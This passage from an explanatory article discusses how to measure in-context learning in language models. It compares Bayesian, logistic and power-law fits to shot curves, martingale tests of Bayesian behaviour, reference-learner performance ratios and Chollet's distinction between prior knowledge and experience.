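| Bayesian, parameters shared differently | 0.028 | 0.060 |
| Bayesian, no probabilities shared | 0.027 | 0.182 |

All the formulas fitted the whole curves about equally well, but the main Bayesian version extrapolated best. It also extrapolated best on a second group of models, with an error of 0.047 against 0.073 for the power law. This advantage depends on how the parameters are shared. Sharing them in another way made the Bayesian formula barely better than the power law, and the version with no shared probabilities extrapolated worst of all. That version has the most adjustable parameters, so it probably overfitted the early points.

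On the artificial text, the fitted parameters also made sense. The priors were roughly equal, as expected from training data drawn equally from the five sources. K was generally higher when each demonstration was longer and so contained more information.

The case is weaker for real language models. Arora and colleagues fitted the formulas to seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average errors were 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for the logistic curve and 0.168 for the power law, and most differences between formulas were not statistically significant. These errors are about six times those on the artificial text, and they measure only how well the formulas fit, not how well they extrapolate.

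### Why a good fit does not make a model Bayesian

If four formulas fit equally well, the fit cannot show which process produced the curve. Arora and colleagues accept this and claim only that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation. A better fit for the power law would not rule out that interpretation, because a Bayesian learner can also produce a power law. When it estimates an unknown proportion, such as the share of red balls in an urn, the gap between its predictions and the best possible ones shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

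Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a stronger test based on the martingale property, which Bayesian learners must satisfy and others need not. Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a biased coin and predicts heads on the next flip with probability 0.70. It then generates 25 more flips, adds them to the prompt and predicts again. A single run may raise or lower the prediction, but the average over many runs should still be 0.70, because the generated flips add no information about the coin. If the average drifts to 0.75, the model is treating its own output as evidence.

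Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, comparing each with a Bayesian model given the same data. With 50 observed zeros and ones and 25 made-up values, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were more common with 100 made-up values. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both violated it in a test with short texts about patients' symptoms and diseases.

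Models can also be compared by how fast their uncertainty shrinks as they see more data. For a Bayesian learner on these tasks, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread of its estimates. In tests, the spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the expected rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This seems right as a claim about exact Bayesian inference. Order sensitivity also supports it, since a learner that treats the demonstrations as independent draws from one task should give the same answer in any order. But the long runs are weaker evidence than the short ones, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it makes at least one in 22% of runs of 25 steps and 63% of runs of 100. Falck and colleagues allowed for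 this by keeping most runs short and removing outliers. Their data were also very simple, and the models are now several generations old.

The two studies can both be right, because a model may be inconsistent in ways that the martingale test detects while its average curve still looks much like a Bayesian learner's. In that case, the fitted ρ and K are useful descriptions of the curve, but an experimenter who reads them as the model's actual beliefs is assuming that the model does Bayesian inference, which is still in dispute.

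### Comparing the model with a reference learner

A slowly rising curve can mean that a model learns poorly or that the demonstrations contain little information. An experimenter can tell which by giving the same demonstrations to a reference learner, a standard algorithm whose accuracy shows how much can be learned from them.

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on random linear functions of 20 numbers, with a new function in each prompt. Least squares, the best method for this problem, needs 20 examples to reach zero error. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the average error of least squares with k examples is 1 − k/20 up to that point. A model with an error of 0.5 after ten examples has therefore learned all it could from them.

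The transformer's error closely followed that of least squares. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples, when least squares had reached zero, and 0.0006 with 40. Predicting from the most similar examples was much less accurate, so the transformer was doing more than copying close matches.

The model also could not have been recalling a function from training. It was trained on 32 million random functions, but even the best match among them would have given an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on only 10,000 functions, where the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, and that model still reached a similar accuracy.

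Prior knowledge can also put a model ahead of a reference learner, as it did for Goddard and colleagues' models trained on a narrow range of functions. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on functions in which only 3 of the 20 input numbers mattered. It beat least squares but only matched Lasso, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights. The choice of reference learner therefore determines how much of a model's prior knowledge counts as an advantage in the comparison.

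Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, turned the comparison into a number, the performance ratio:

ratio = demonstrations the model needs to reach a target / demonstrations the best learner needs to reach it

The researchers trained transformers to predict noisy curves made up of an unknown number of waves. The best possible learner for this task is a Bayesian method that averages over every number of waves. To set the targets, the researchers ranked, from worst to best, all the error levels that the transformer reached with up to 100 demonstrations. The table gives the average ratio over nine combinations of signal and noise.

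| Target, as the share of those error levels that it beats | Performance ratio |
|---|---|
| Up to 30% | At most 1.1 |
| 70% | About 1.2 |
| 99% | About 1.45 |

For easy targets, which took up to about 19 demonstrations on average, the transformer was nearly as efficient as possible. For the hardest targets, it needed about 45% more demonstrations than the best learner. Joo and Klabjan also compared it with three standard methods that choose a single number of waves. The transformer was the most efficient for the easy targets. For the hard ones, it failed to reach the target in about 20% of cases (probably two of the nine combinations), even with three times as many demonstrations as the best method.

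The transformer's error kept falling throughout, so an ordinary shot curve would hardly have shown its declining efficiency. The decline makes sense if the transformer's error always exceeds the best learner's by a small fixed amount. Suppose the best learner's error after k demonstrations is C / √k, where C is a constant, and the transformer's is 0.01 higher. To reach an error of q, the transformer needs (q / (q − 0.01))² times as many demonstrations. This ratio is 1.11 for a target of 0.2, 1.23 for 0.1 and 1.56 for 0.05. Late in the curve, each demonstration reduces the error so little that closing even a small gap takes many more.

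Joo and Klabjan argue that this inefficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning, but their proof assumes that the gap never closes, and the evidence for that assumption comes from their experiments. They trained the transformers on prompts with 50 demonstrations, while the hardest targets usually required more. Some loss of efficiency appeared within 50 demonstrations, and larger models and longer training prompts narrowed the gap without changing its general shape. But all of these were small transformers trained on one kind of task, so whether large language models have the same problem is an open question.

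The ratio can still be useful for language models on invented tasks, where the experimenter can run a good algorithm on the same demonstrations. The algorithm has to get the same number of examples as the model, but the simple classifiers in de Wynter's formal-language study got a different number. For most natural-language tasks nobody knows the best possible learner, so the ratio only compares the model with the chosen algorithm.

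### Models that start with different knowledge

A fair reference learner isn't enough to make two language models comparable, because one may know more about the task before it sees any demonstrations. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's priors, which it starts with, from its experience, which is its practice on the task. Developers can produce a high score by supplying enough of either, so the score alone doesn't show how well the system learns. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its priors, its experience and how far the test goes beyond what it has practised. By this definition, comparing two systems' skills shows which is more intelligent only if their priors and experience were similar.

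The shot count, k, measures only the experience in the prompt. It does not count the thousands of similar tasks that a language model's training may have included, whether those are called prior knowledge or earlier experience. In the earlier worked example, starting with a belief of 0.5 in the right task instead of 0.01 moved the whole curve to the left. If the two curves belonged to two models, the model that started at 0.01 would need nine demonstrations to give the correct answer a probability of at least 0.7, and the model that started at 0.5 would need only two, although each demonstration provides the same amount of evidence to both.

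Comparing only models with the same zero-shot score does not solve this. Two models can both score 50% on a yes/no task with made-up labels even though only one was trained on many tasks of that type. That model needs fewer examples because it has fewer possible rules to choose between, just as the transformer trained on problems where only three numbers mattered needed fewer examples than least squares.

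Chollet defines the amounts of prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs. No general method can calculate those lengths, so the definition doesn't provide a correction for a shot curve. More practically, Chollet suggests that a test should list the prior knowledge it assumes. For the parcel codes described earlier, the list would include the names of the sizes and colours and the idea that a code can have two independent parts, but not the codes themselves.

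The two runs without demonstrations described earlier, one withholding the rule and one stating it, can be used to check that list for each model. If the reference learner reaches 80% with 20 demonstrations, model A with 30 and model B with 45, the performance ratios are 1.5 for A and 2.25 for B. If both models also score near chance when the rule is withheld and near the maximum when it is stated, these ratios support the claim that A needed fewer demonstrations for this rule. To claim that A is the better learner, we would also need to know how much practice each model had with similar puzzles in training, which only the developers can find out for commercial models.
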